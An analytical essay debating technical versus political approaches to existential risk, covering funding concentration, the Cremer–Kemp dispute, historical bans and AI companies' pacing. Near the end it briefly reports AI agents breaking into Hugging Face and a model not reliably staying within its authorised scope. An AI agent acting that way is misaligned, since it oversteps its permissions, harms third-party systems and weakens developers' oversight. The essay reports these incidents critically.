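In the late 1970s, Britain, a democracy, and the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, both needed better containment of dangerous pathogens. In 1978, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, which had a laboratory that worked on the virus. A year later, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

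Defenders think most specific hazards would require technical work even in a fair and equal society. Such a society would still have to detect a new virus before it spread, and if it built a powerful AI, it would have to find out whether the system would follow instructions. A good air filter also works whoever wins the next election, while the benefits of a political reform may end when the government that passed it leaves office.

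The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak also shows the limits of such a fix. By the usual account, workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. A new filter would have prevented the deaths, but the plant would have kept making anthrax for the Soviet Union's illegal weapons programme. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the military cause only in 1992.

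The argument also supports narrow measures better than it supports technical ones. To prevent pandemics, longtermists recommend flexible vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, and campaigns against experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The campaigns are political but as narrowly aimed as the vaccines.

This distinction was rather lost when Cremer and Kemp released their paper. They wrote that it was unclear why speeding up some technologies and slowing others should be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones. A commenter called Rubi complained under their Effective Altruism Forum post that they had skipped the defenders' case for the first approach. That case is that a ban can fail if one capable country ignores it, whereas a vaccine protects the people who take it whatever other countries do. Longtermists don't control the world's laboratories, and many of them would slow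 dangerous technologies down if they could.

Cremer answered that differential technological development had too little peer-reviewed research behind it to be central to policy. The complaint was reasonable, but weak evidence for that strategy doesn't support an alternative, and she and Kemp said they took no position on which strategy was right.

The defenders' case is much weaker for AI than for vaccines. Even if one developer learns to make its systems safe, a rival's unsafe system can still harm everyone. A safety technique protects the world only if every leading developer uses it, which may require a law or an agreement. Defenders can reply that no law could require a technique that nobody had invented. That is a good reason to start the research now, but not to put off work on the law until the research is finished.

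### Crowded and slow

Opposing sides in politics spend a great deal of money, much of which cancels out. In 2022, a political committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who campaigned on preventing pandemics. Flynn lost the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon by a wide margin. The same money could have paid for years of work on vaccines or protective masks, which nobody is trying to make fail.

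One lost primary is a poor test of politics in general, because politics isn't a single cause. Many people lobby on taxes and abortion, but very few lobby on the rules for ordering synthetic DNA. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees redirected a significant sum, at very little cost, by helping to change a few words in a directive. The deliberative assemblies that Cremer and Kemp proposed were also thoroughly neglected in 2021. Someone who takes neglectedness seriously should therefore compare particular reforms with particular research projects rather than dismiss all of politics as crowded.

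Political change may also come too late. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a reform that would remove it takes 30 years to achieve. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A modest technical measure ready in five years could save more lives than the reform. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years find this argument especially persuasive.

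The argument from urgency assumes that the technical measure will arrive on time. In 1984, the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing within about two years. More than forty years later, there is still no approved vaccine. Parliaments are slow, but they can pass an emergency law in a week, while nobody can make a scientific discovery happen on schedule. Urgency is therefore a good reason to prefer whatever can be ready soon, which for some hazards could be a licensing rule.

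### Friends in both parties

Researchers who join a political side may lose the trust of everyone on the other, and with it the chance of bipartisan support. In 1991, the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar sponsored a programme to help former Soviet states dismantle missiles and secure nuclear material. It deactivated thousands of warheads, and Congress kept funding it under both parties. Legislators could support this practical work without agreeing about capitalism, inequality or the size of the defence budget. If Nunn and Lugar had tied the programme to a wider attack on the military-industrial complex, it would probably have lost many votes in Congress.

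Defenders make a similar point about access to companies. Replying to Torres in 2021, they argued that longtermists who campaigned for a general halt to technology would probably fail, and would lose their chance to make it safer from the inside. Some longtermists were already working with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Technical work doesn't guarantee neutrality. Anthropic does a large amount of safety research, yet in October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of frightening people in order to shape regulation to its advantage. Sacks was objecting to its support for regulation, so a company that did only research might have avoided the accusation. But its researchers would then have kept their access by staying silent about the law, and they would have had to judge whether the access was worth the silence. A safety team that can advise its employer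 on everything except whether to build the system has less influence than its position suggests.

### The older quarrel over effective altruism

Effective altruists had defended themselves against a similar charge before most of them turned to existential risk. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls longtermism an outgrowth of effective altruism, and the later dispute likewise grew out of the earlier one. In the earlier dispute, the choice was usually between malaria nets and changing the global economy.

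Srinivasan complained that MacAskill's book hardly discussed the causes of global misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour. She wrote that effective altruism "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with ...". She accepted that nothing in its principles required this, and that effective altruists ought to support an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good.

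Srinivasan's more difficult objection concerned the arithmetic. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. About one in thirty past students of her degree who wanted to enter Parliament had succeeded, and he valued the student's attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone could do the same for a would-be revolutionary. Nobody has a record of past attempts that would give the odds of achieving a society unlike any that has existed, or a monetary value for living in it. She suspected that people would use such flexible calculations to get the answers they wanted, and was not surprised that the movement was popular in Silicon Valley.

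The movement took the review fairly well. In *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, an effective altruist praised the reviewer's effort to understand the movement's position and asked others to learn from it.

Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argued that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. If the evidence favours institutional reform, effective altruists should by their own method pursue it, and he left open the possibility that they should spend most of their time and money on it. But he rejected the idea that people should work on root causes regardless of whether they are likely to succeed.

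Berkey told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that working for reform would make more sense if millions of others were already committed to it. He borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argued that nobody would criticise a doctor for treating wounded soldiers instead of working to abolish war.

The analogy works against critics who think that only root causes matter, but it fits existential risk less well. Army doctors send many of their patients back to the front, where the generals decide what to do with them, so even medical work isn't fully separate from the war. Berkey's point about the missing millions also has a weakness, because a movement never starts if everyone waits to join until it is likely to succeed. A lone donor can't do much about this, but a large foundation can pay for the first few years of a campaign.

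Berkey's strongest evidence doesn't apply to existential risk. He could contrast a doubtful political campaign with a charity that distributes malaria nets, and randomised trials have found that treated nets reduce child deaths by about a sixth. No trial has tested a way to prevent extinction, so a longtermist who chooses AI safety research over political reform is choosing between two efforts that are both unlikely to succeed.

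Berkey thought that effective altruists who support work on existential risk should be open to political reforms that are unlikely to succeed but would bring very large benefits, since they already accept that trade-off. He also asked the critics why they favoured such reforms but often dismissed efforts to prevent extinction that were also unlikely to succeed. Both sides need to answer him, and they cannot do so by appealing to the general principle that probability matters.

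### An invented comparison

These numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose the total risk of existential catastrophe this century is 10%, and one hazard, perhaps an engineered pandemic, contributes 5 percentage points of that. A donor can afford only one of two projects that cost the same.

The technical project has a 10% chance of working, and would then cut the pandemic risk, which is 5 points, by 2%. Its expected gain is 0.10 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.01 points. The political project is a reform that would make governments more careful with every dangerous technology. It has a 1% chance of success but would cut the total risk, which is 10 points, by 10%. Its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.10 × 10, also 0.01 points.

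So far the reform and the technical project have the same expected gain. But a reform can backfire, for example by driving research into secret military laboratories. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that it raises the total risk by 10%. This reduces the reform's expected gain by 0.002 × 0.10 × 10, or 0.002 points, to 0.008, which makes the technical project slightly better.

That ranking depends almost entirely on the guess about political success:

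| Chance that the reform succeeds | Expected gain, after the 0.2% chance that it backfires |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 points |
| 1% | 0.008 points |
| 1.2% | 0.010 points (equal to the technical project) |
| 2% | 0.018 points |

The better choice changes between a 1% chance and a 1.2% chance, and nobody can reliably tell those apart for a reform that no country has tried, though an expert on legislation might be able to tell 1% from 30%. The reform's net gain also depends on when it takes effect, dropping from 0.008 points to 0.004 if half of the century's risk comes first.

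The example helps the defenders by showing that a reform can be far more ambitious than a vaccine project and still be a worse use of the money. But it also shows that the framework can't justify a general preference for technical work. People who already think politics is hopeless will put the odds at 0.5%, people who think only politics works will put them at 2%, and each will find their opinion confirmed, as Srinivasan feared. If both guesses seem reasonable, it probably makes sense to fund some technical and some political work, which would also reveal more about the odds than more estimates would.

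### What the critics answer

Critics can accept all of this arithmetic and still object to how people use it. An engineer can usually report progress, such as a test that detects a virus sooner. A campaigner may have nothing to show for ten years and then win everything in a month. If a funder discounts whatever it can't measure, it will choose the engineer even when the campaigner's expected gain is larger. This would be a mistake by the funder's own standards, since a detection test is measurable but its effect on the chance of extinction is a guess. (Whether funders really do this is a question about grants.)

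The other answer is that a technical result belongs in practice to whoever has the power to use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the best-known methods in AI safety research, is an example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced its modern form as a way for AI systems to learn goals that people find hard to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways the program predicted the person would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

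OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In November 2022, OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT. Millions of people signed up, and Google and other companies hurried to release competing products. Safety researchers had developed the technique to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped to make AI much more profitable, and so helped to intensify the race that many of them feared.

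The method also does not determine whose wishes the AI should follow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. A company or government with different aims could use the same technique with different instructions.

Christiano defended the research in 2023. He thought it had done more good than harm and had little effect on commercial progress, because simpler methods worked nearly as well and others would have developed this one anyway. He also argued that researchers can hardly work on the harder problems of AI safety before they have solved the basic ones. He may be right, though nobody can check what would have happened without his paper. But if others would have developed the method anyway, the research also deserves less credit for making AI safer.

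In the invented comparison, the reform could backfire but the technical project could not. If the hazard were AI instead of a pandemic, the research might have a 1% chance of speeding up a race and raising the risk from AI by 5%. That would reduce the project's expected gain by 0.01 × 0.05 × 5, or 0.0025 points, to 0.0075, slightly below the reform's 0.008.

This objection applies to some technical work much more than to other work. More obedient AI could help a would-be dictator, but a stockpile of face masks would give him very little power. The case for putting technical work first is therefore strongest for protective equipment that anyone can use, and much weaker for research that makes a few companies' most powerful systems easier to control and sell.

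## Whether funders and membership bias the field

Critics suspect that funders prefer work they can measure. If they do, existential-risk studies may favour technical work because of who pays for it. The field's institutes also have salaries to pay and reputations to protect, so outsiders can reasonably ask whether these interests bias their research, as researchers ask about a ministry or an oil company.

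### Who pays

Coefficient Giving now spends several times as much on AI safety alone as donors gave to all longtermist causes in 2021. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Most of the money it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

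Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, of which these are the largest:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

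Many of these numbers are best guesses, and Manifund is a small funder itself. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks. On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 13 funders' money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026.

The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one donor, though it has fewer independent donors than the list suggests. Moskovitz gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn gave the rest. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

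Much of the new money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic among the investors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that listing Anthropic and OpenAI on the stock market would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. He calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

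A donor with shares in an AI company could sincerely want AI to be safe and still prefer safety research to a moratorium that would make the shares worthless. Having this motive doesn't prove that a donor has acted on it. Some funders have tried to remove the motive. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient said that by default it would donate its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants independent. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

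### What the money buys

This money doesn't divide neatly into technical, governance and political work, but the technical part has grown quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the letter and the September post count grants the same way, technical research rose from about 27% to 45% of the total. The rest includes security and training programmes, and some trainees may go on to work in policy.

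Grant sizes also give some evidence of funders' priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offered between $200,000 and $2 million a year for work on policy, law or international coordination. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because funders usually negotiate their biggest grants privately rather than through open calls.

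Funding for governance also rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. It counts events in the field's history and finds that philosophy and strategy fell from 67% of them in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Longview supported American policy advocacy in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about one of its funds.

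Some of these donors give much less to dangers other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimates that 86% of the fund's money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, received about $161,000, less than 0.5% of the total.

### Who publishes and who belongs

*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, is the first systematic count of the literature. In July 2024, they searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They linked documents that cite the same works, sorted them into clusters, and discarded clusters on unrelated subjects such as the risks of an illness, which left 1,105 documents. Kemp is a co-author, and others work at organisations that produce much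 of this literature.

As in Sundaram and Mani's search, most of the publications (around 60%) came from the United States and Britain. Judging by first names, about 75% of the authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. AI was the largest subject and climate change a close second. Governance's share of the literature had shrunk, and nuclear war did not form a cluster of its own. The method finds only publications that use those two phrases, so it misses many technical AI papers and most historians of nuclear weapons.

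Climate change is prominent in the literature but not in the big donors' grants, which is some evidence that those donors don't decide what everyone studies. Universities and governments fund a great deal of climate research, so climate researchers can write about catastrophe without money from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

The field's defenders could say that most academic fields have a narrow membership. The comparison supports them on gender, since about a quarter of the field's authors are women, and Vincent Larivière and colleagues found in 2013 that women accounted for fewer than 30% of authorships across all the sciences. But it is a poor defence of the field's concentration in the United States and Britain, which together produce under a fifth of the world's science and engineering articles.

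Surveys of effective altruists give a rough picture of the community around the field. In the 2022 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about two thirds of respondents were men, about three quarters were white, and about three quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Respondents chose to take part, and many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, so the survey can't show who studies existential risk.

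### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was helping to pay for AI policy staff in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits fellows and places them in government offices. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from the present harms of AI. Horizon denied that it promoted its funder's views.

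The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and legislators like the free expertise. But a donor who pays to train experts and also funds the groups that lobby them has two ways to influence a bill. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire the technical experts philanthropy supports. To show that the fellows changed policy, critics would need to compare offices with fellows to similar offices without them, or trace particular clauses to particular fellows.

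### The quarrel over *Democratising Risk*

When Cremer and Kemp released their paper in December 2021, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th version and that more than 20 people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers, she wrote, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars warned privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding. She said that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified.

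Several funders replied under her post. The philosopher William MacAskill said he was sorry about what the two had gone through and offered to help pay for serious criticism of longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions, and a third wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds also wanted to fund critiques.

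Rubi, the commenter who had complained about the paper's treatment of differential technological development, reasonably asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and what trying to prevent publication had meant in practice. Cremer named none of the people involved, so outsiders can't check her account. The funders' promises are also weak evidence, because it is easy to be gracious in public. Both accounts may be true, since scholars can fear a funder who bears them no grudge, and that fear alone may keep them quiet.

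Rubi also argued that funders may rightly stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, and should limit the reach of harmful ones. Another commenter replied that judgements of an argument's quality are hard to separate from disagreement with its conclusion. A funder will probably give the same reason whether it rejects a critic for careless work or for disagreeing, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of either motive.

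### Four ways money could bias research

Funders could bias the field by choosing who enters it. Suppose 100 people apply for research posts, and half think AI is the greatest danger while half think nuclear war is. If a funder hires 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, about 80% of the resulting papers will stress AI, even if nobody changes what they write to please the funder.

Donors have this kind of influence. Coefficient was an early backer of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that now accepts 4–7% of its applicants. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient also supports, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, some to people changing careers. But neither fact shows that selectors reject people for their opinions. Evidence for that would have to come from the rejected applications.

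The evidence that funders influence the choice of topics is better, because they say so themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff describe "creative steering and reshaping" of proposals and creating new grantees to fill gaps they have identified. The analyst of the Survival and Flourishing Fund had seen many past grantees move mainly into AI within a year or two. Some may have moved because funding was available, while others probably noticed how fast AI was improving. Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy because the subject is less neglected than others.

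Self-censorship is harder to measure because unwritten papers leave no record. Cremer reported that people had thanked her privately for arguments they would not make in public. An anonymous commenter under her post expected that open disagreement would destroy any chance of a job or grant in effective altruism. Both accounts describe fear of punishment but do not report that anyone was punished.

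In October 2026, according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled a grant recommendation after finding a researcher's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. "Inflame" is much vaguer than a ban on supporting calls for violence, which would be easy to defend, and a cautious applicant might drop a harsh but accurate criticism of an AI company.

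There is very little evidence that money has changed anyone's conclusions in existential-risk studies. In medicine, where researchers have tested for this directly, a 2017 Cochrane review found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. A similar study could compare risk estimates by researchers who depend on longtermist donors with estimates by researchers who don't. Even a large difference might come from selection, so the best test would follow the same people before and after they received a grant.

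### Paying for criticism

Cremer and Kemp both held posts at leading institutes in the field when they wrote their paper. In 2022, effective altruists ran a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the main paper on AI-enabled coups, was one of Coefficient's longest-serving staff members until he left in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had argued that the field overlooks slow routes to catastrophe, among the fund's grant judges.

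For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a Freedom Track for work on avoiding "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies and elsewhere. It planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on the track, but recommended $31 million, about half of the main round. (The track's judges could support any eligible application, so some of that money may have gone to other subjects.)

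All this is strong evidence against the idea that funders won't pay for work on power, but weaker evidence that they would pay for work on their own power. A donor can finance research on how a president might use AI to seize a country without wanting anyone to examine how donors choose grants.

### Grants by vote

Cremer wanted effective altruists to break up their big funding bodies and give more people control over how the money is spent. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with a prize-winning mathematician, Coefficient approved $10 million to help them set up an AI safety institute, which is faster than any assembly could have acted.

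Opponents of democratic grant-making also fear that a majority would reject risky or unpopular projects. Berger thinks philanthropy is especially suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have strong ethical arguments behind them but wouldn't win a vote. In his letter, he gives the example of MATS, which was a side project by some students when Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, and had five members in its first cohort. Voters from a broad public would probably have chosen something more familiar. But Berger picked MATS because it succeeded, so the example can't show how often such early bets fail.

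The objection applies more to majority voting than to sharing power. Suppose ten people control a budget, and each admires a different strange project that the other nine dislike. A majority vote would fund none of the projects. If each person could spend a tenth of the money alone, all ten projects would get some funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does this on a small scale by giving about 40 people their own budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. This allows for unusual tastes, but it isn't democratic, because Tallinn or the fund's advisers choose the 40. Researchers could elect them instead, or the fund could draw them by lot from qualified people in many countries. Some of the people chosen this way would waste their budgets, but presumably some professional grantmakers do too.

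Letting the public decide how to spend the money is harder. If donors require an assembly to spend it on preventing extinction, they settle one of the questions the reformers want to open. If they don't, the assembly might reasonably spend it on something else, such as hospitals. Donors such as Moskovitz can also refuse to hand over their money. A limited experiment would require less of him. Coefficient could give 5% of its AI safety money to people chosen by lot, let them fund whatever they thought would reduce the risk, and compare their grants with its own after ten years. At its 2026 level of spending, the 5% would be about $50 million a year.

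## Whether politics can restrain dangerous technology

If dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides, people can only prepare for them, for instance by developing vaccines against engineered viruses. Most of the money should then go to technical work, regardless of how donors choose their grants. But if governments can stop such technologies, or even delay them by a few decades, existential-risk studies has neglected an important remedy and the critics' case is much stronger.

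A technology can be inevitable in the weak sense that somebody will develop it eventually, or in the strong sense that somebody will develop it soon and put it to dangerous use, whatever governments do. Even if engineered pandemics were inevitable in the weak sense, a ban that delayed them by eighty years would protect nearly everyone now alive.

### Bostrom's box of sand

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research effort to sand poured into a large box, which represents the space of possible capabilities. Where people pour the sand determines which piles grow first, but the box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

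Even neglected technologies get developed, because progress in other areas makes them easier until a tiny effort is enough. In 2017, for example, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The price of DNA had fallen because many other laboratories wanted cheap DNA for harmless purposes. If Bostrom is right, a ban on making such viruses becomes harder to enforce every decade.

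The conjecture still allows politics a large role. Bostrom accepted that it would be false if people could develop an important capability but never did, which is what a permanent ban would achieve. He added that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture also has no dates, so a government can't use it to predict whether a ban would fail in ten years or in a thousand.

### Competition between societies

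Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect less delay. His theory of military-economic adaptationism holds that societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to outcompete those that don't, so few can refuse it for long. The interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* uses the example of Japan, which had deliberately limited its technology for centuries. In 1853, Commodore Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and the United States forced Japan to open to trade. Within 15 years, Japan had overturned its system of government and was hurrying to catch up.

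Japan's experience is good evidence against restraint by one country alone, but weaker evidence against an agreement between rivals, because the United States had never promised to do without steamships. Japan's policy also lasted more than two hundred years, and a ban on engineered viruses that lasted that long would be a very good result.

Cremer and Kemp object that technologies often spread for reasons other than their superiority. They write that early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners switched to steam because they could put the engines in cities, near large numbers of desperate workers. The example is evidence against the idea that the most efficient machine is always adopted, but it hardly counts against Dafoe, since the owners were looking for an economic advantage and seem to have found one.

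Dafoe's account of AI may help the critics more than he intends. He says some of the main ideas behind modern AI had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, somebody was very likely to make the breakthroughs, since any PhD student could experiment. If so, governments could delay further breakthroughs by limiting access to computing power, without watching every researcher. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which would make such a limit easier to enforce.

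He doesn't think technological development is entirely inevitable either. He believes people can influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first, and he wants coordinated international governance of AI. So he disagrees with Cremer and Kemp mostly about how much a campaign can achieve when competitors have strong reasons to resist it.

### Speeding up, slowing down and banning

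The field's usual compromise is differential technological development, or developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which unbuilt technologies will be riskier. They also point out that technologies depend on one another, so controlling their order of arrival would presumably take finely tuned regulation worldwide. Bans and moratoria seem simpler to them.

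Their objection is strongest against the half of the strategy that slows dangerous technology. To slow a technology everywhere, governments would need inspections, penalties and the cooperation of their rivals, much as they would to ban it. Anyone who thinks governments could manage this already accepts that politics can restrain technology for a time. Speeding up protective technology needs no such cooperation, but a strategy that did only this would be ordinary research funding and would leave the dangerous technology unrestrained.

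Bans are complicated, though. A law against making viruses more dangerous has to define "dangerous", and the same experiment may help both a vaccine designer and a terrorist. Whether a ban or differential development is better probably depends on the technology.

### Four bans

Cremer and Kemp's main historical example is the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which they think successfully curtailed further research. One apparent success is thin evidence, and other bans turned out quite differently:

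| Ban | Military value | Ease of verification | Public pressure | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile weather modification (1976) | Low | Hard | Moderate | No proven breach |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Disputed | Very hard | Moderate | Huge secret Soviet breach |
| Cloning babies (national laws, mostly since 1997) | Almost none | Hard in the laboratory, easier after a birth | Strong | No confirmed birth |
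| Nuclear tests above ground (1963) | High | Fairly easy | Strong | Good among the main signatories |

Armies gave up weather modification as a weapon, but it had barely worked. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the supply routes from North Vietnam, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. Journalists exposed the programme and the Senate held hearings. The Pentagon could not show that the extra rain had made much difference, and it had stopped the flights four years before the convention, which forbids only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Peaceful cloud seeding, which civilians still find useful, remains legal, and China does a great deal of it.

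The biological weapons ban is a harder case for both sides. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and partly because cheap biological weapons would mostly help poorer countries. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and hid much of its programme inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. Factories can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment, and the convention provided no inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989.

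Competition led the Soviet Union to build biological weapons in secret through Biopreparat, which believers in technological inevitability can cite as evidence. The same competition did not lead the United States to restart its own offensive programme, even after American officials publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1980.

No birth of a human clone has been confirmed in the three decades since Scottish scientists created Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have outlawed human cloning, though the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Demand is weak, because infertile couples have better options and a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up. The method is also very unreliable, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. Yet companies will clone a pet dog for about $50,000, which shows that a cloning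 business can exist where the law and most people tolerate it. This suggests that prohibition and disgust have helped prevent human cloning, although the failure rate alone would deter most clinics.

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests spread radioactive strontium around the world, and scientists found it in children's teeth. Protesters demanded an end to testing. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. France and China did not sign the treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

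### Restraint or loss of interest

A ban restrains people only if they still want what it forbids. The superpowers still wanted nuclear tests in 1963, since they moved them underground. Ending atmospheric tests was therefore a real concession, but a fairly small one, because they could learn most of what they needed underground. The ban on weather warfare required much less of anyone. Nixon gave up biological weapons after deciding he could do without them, while the Soviet leaders wanted them and ignored the ban on them.

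The later history of nuclear testing shows how political pressure and a reduced need for a technology can together restrain its use. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet North Korea was the only country to announce a test from 1999 to 2025. The treaty had made testing disreputable. But the United States and Russia also had data from hundreds of explosions and could check their warheads with computer simulations, so they had less to gain from another test than a new nuclear power would.

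We can't calculate a success rate for bans from four famous cases, and thirty years without a cloned baby is too short to refute Bostrom's conjecture. The cases suggest that a ban is more likely to work when outsiders can detect a breach and the parties still have a tolerable substitute for what they give up. Public pressure helps only if the public knows what is going on. American parents could protest about strontium from nuclear tests because they knew about it, but hardly any Soviet citizens had heard of Biopreparat, their country's secret biological weapons programme.

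By these standards, AI will be difficult to restrain. It has great military and commercial value. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see what a company does with a finished model on its own computers. Specialised systems, such as those that help design medicines, might serve as substitutes if countries agreed to give up more general ones.

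### AI companies slow down

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's theory would predict this change.

In July, employees of the leading companies described the same pressure in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist,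 Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

OpenAI slowed down only after its own systems had misbehaved. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

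By August, the leading developers seemed "sort of paused" to the technology columnist Siegler (2026), writing in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. He compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

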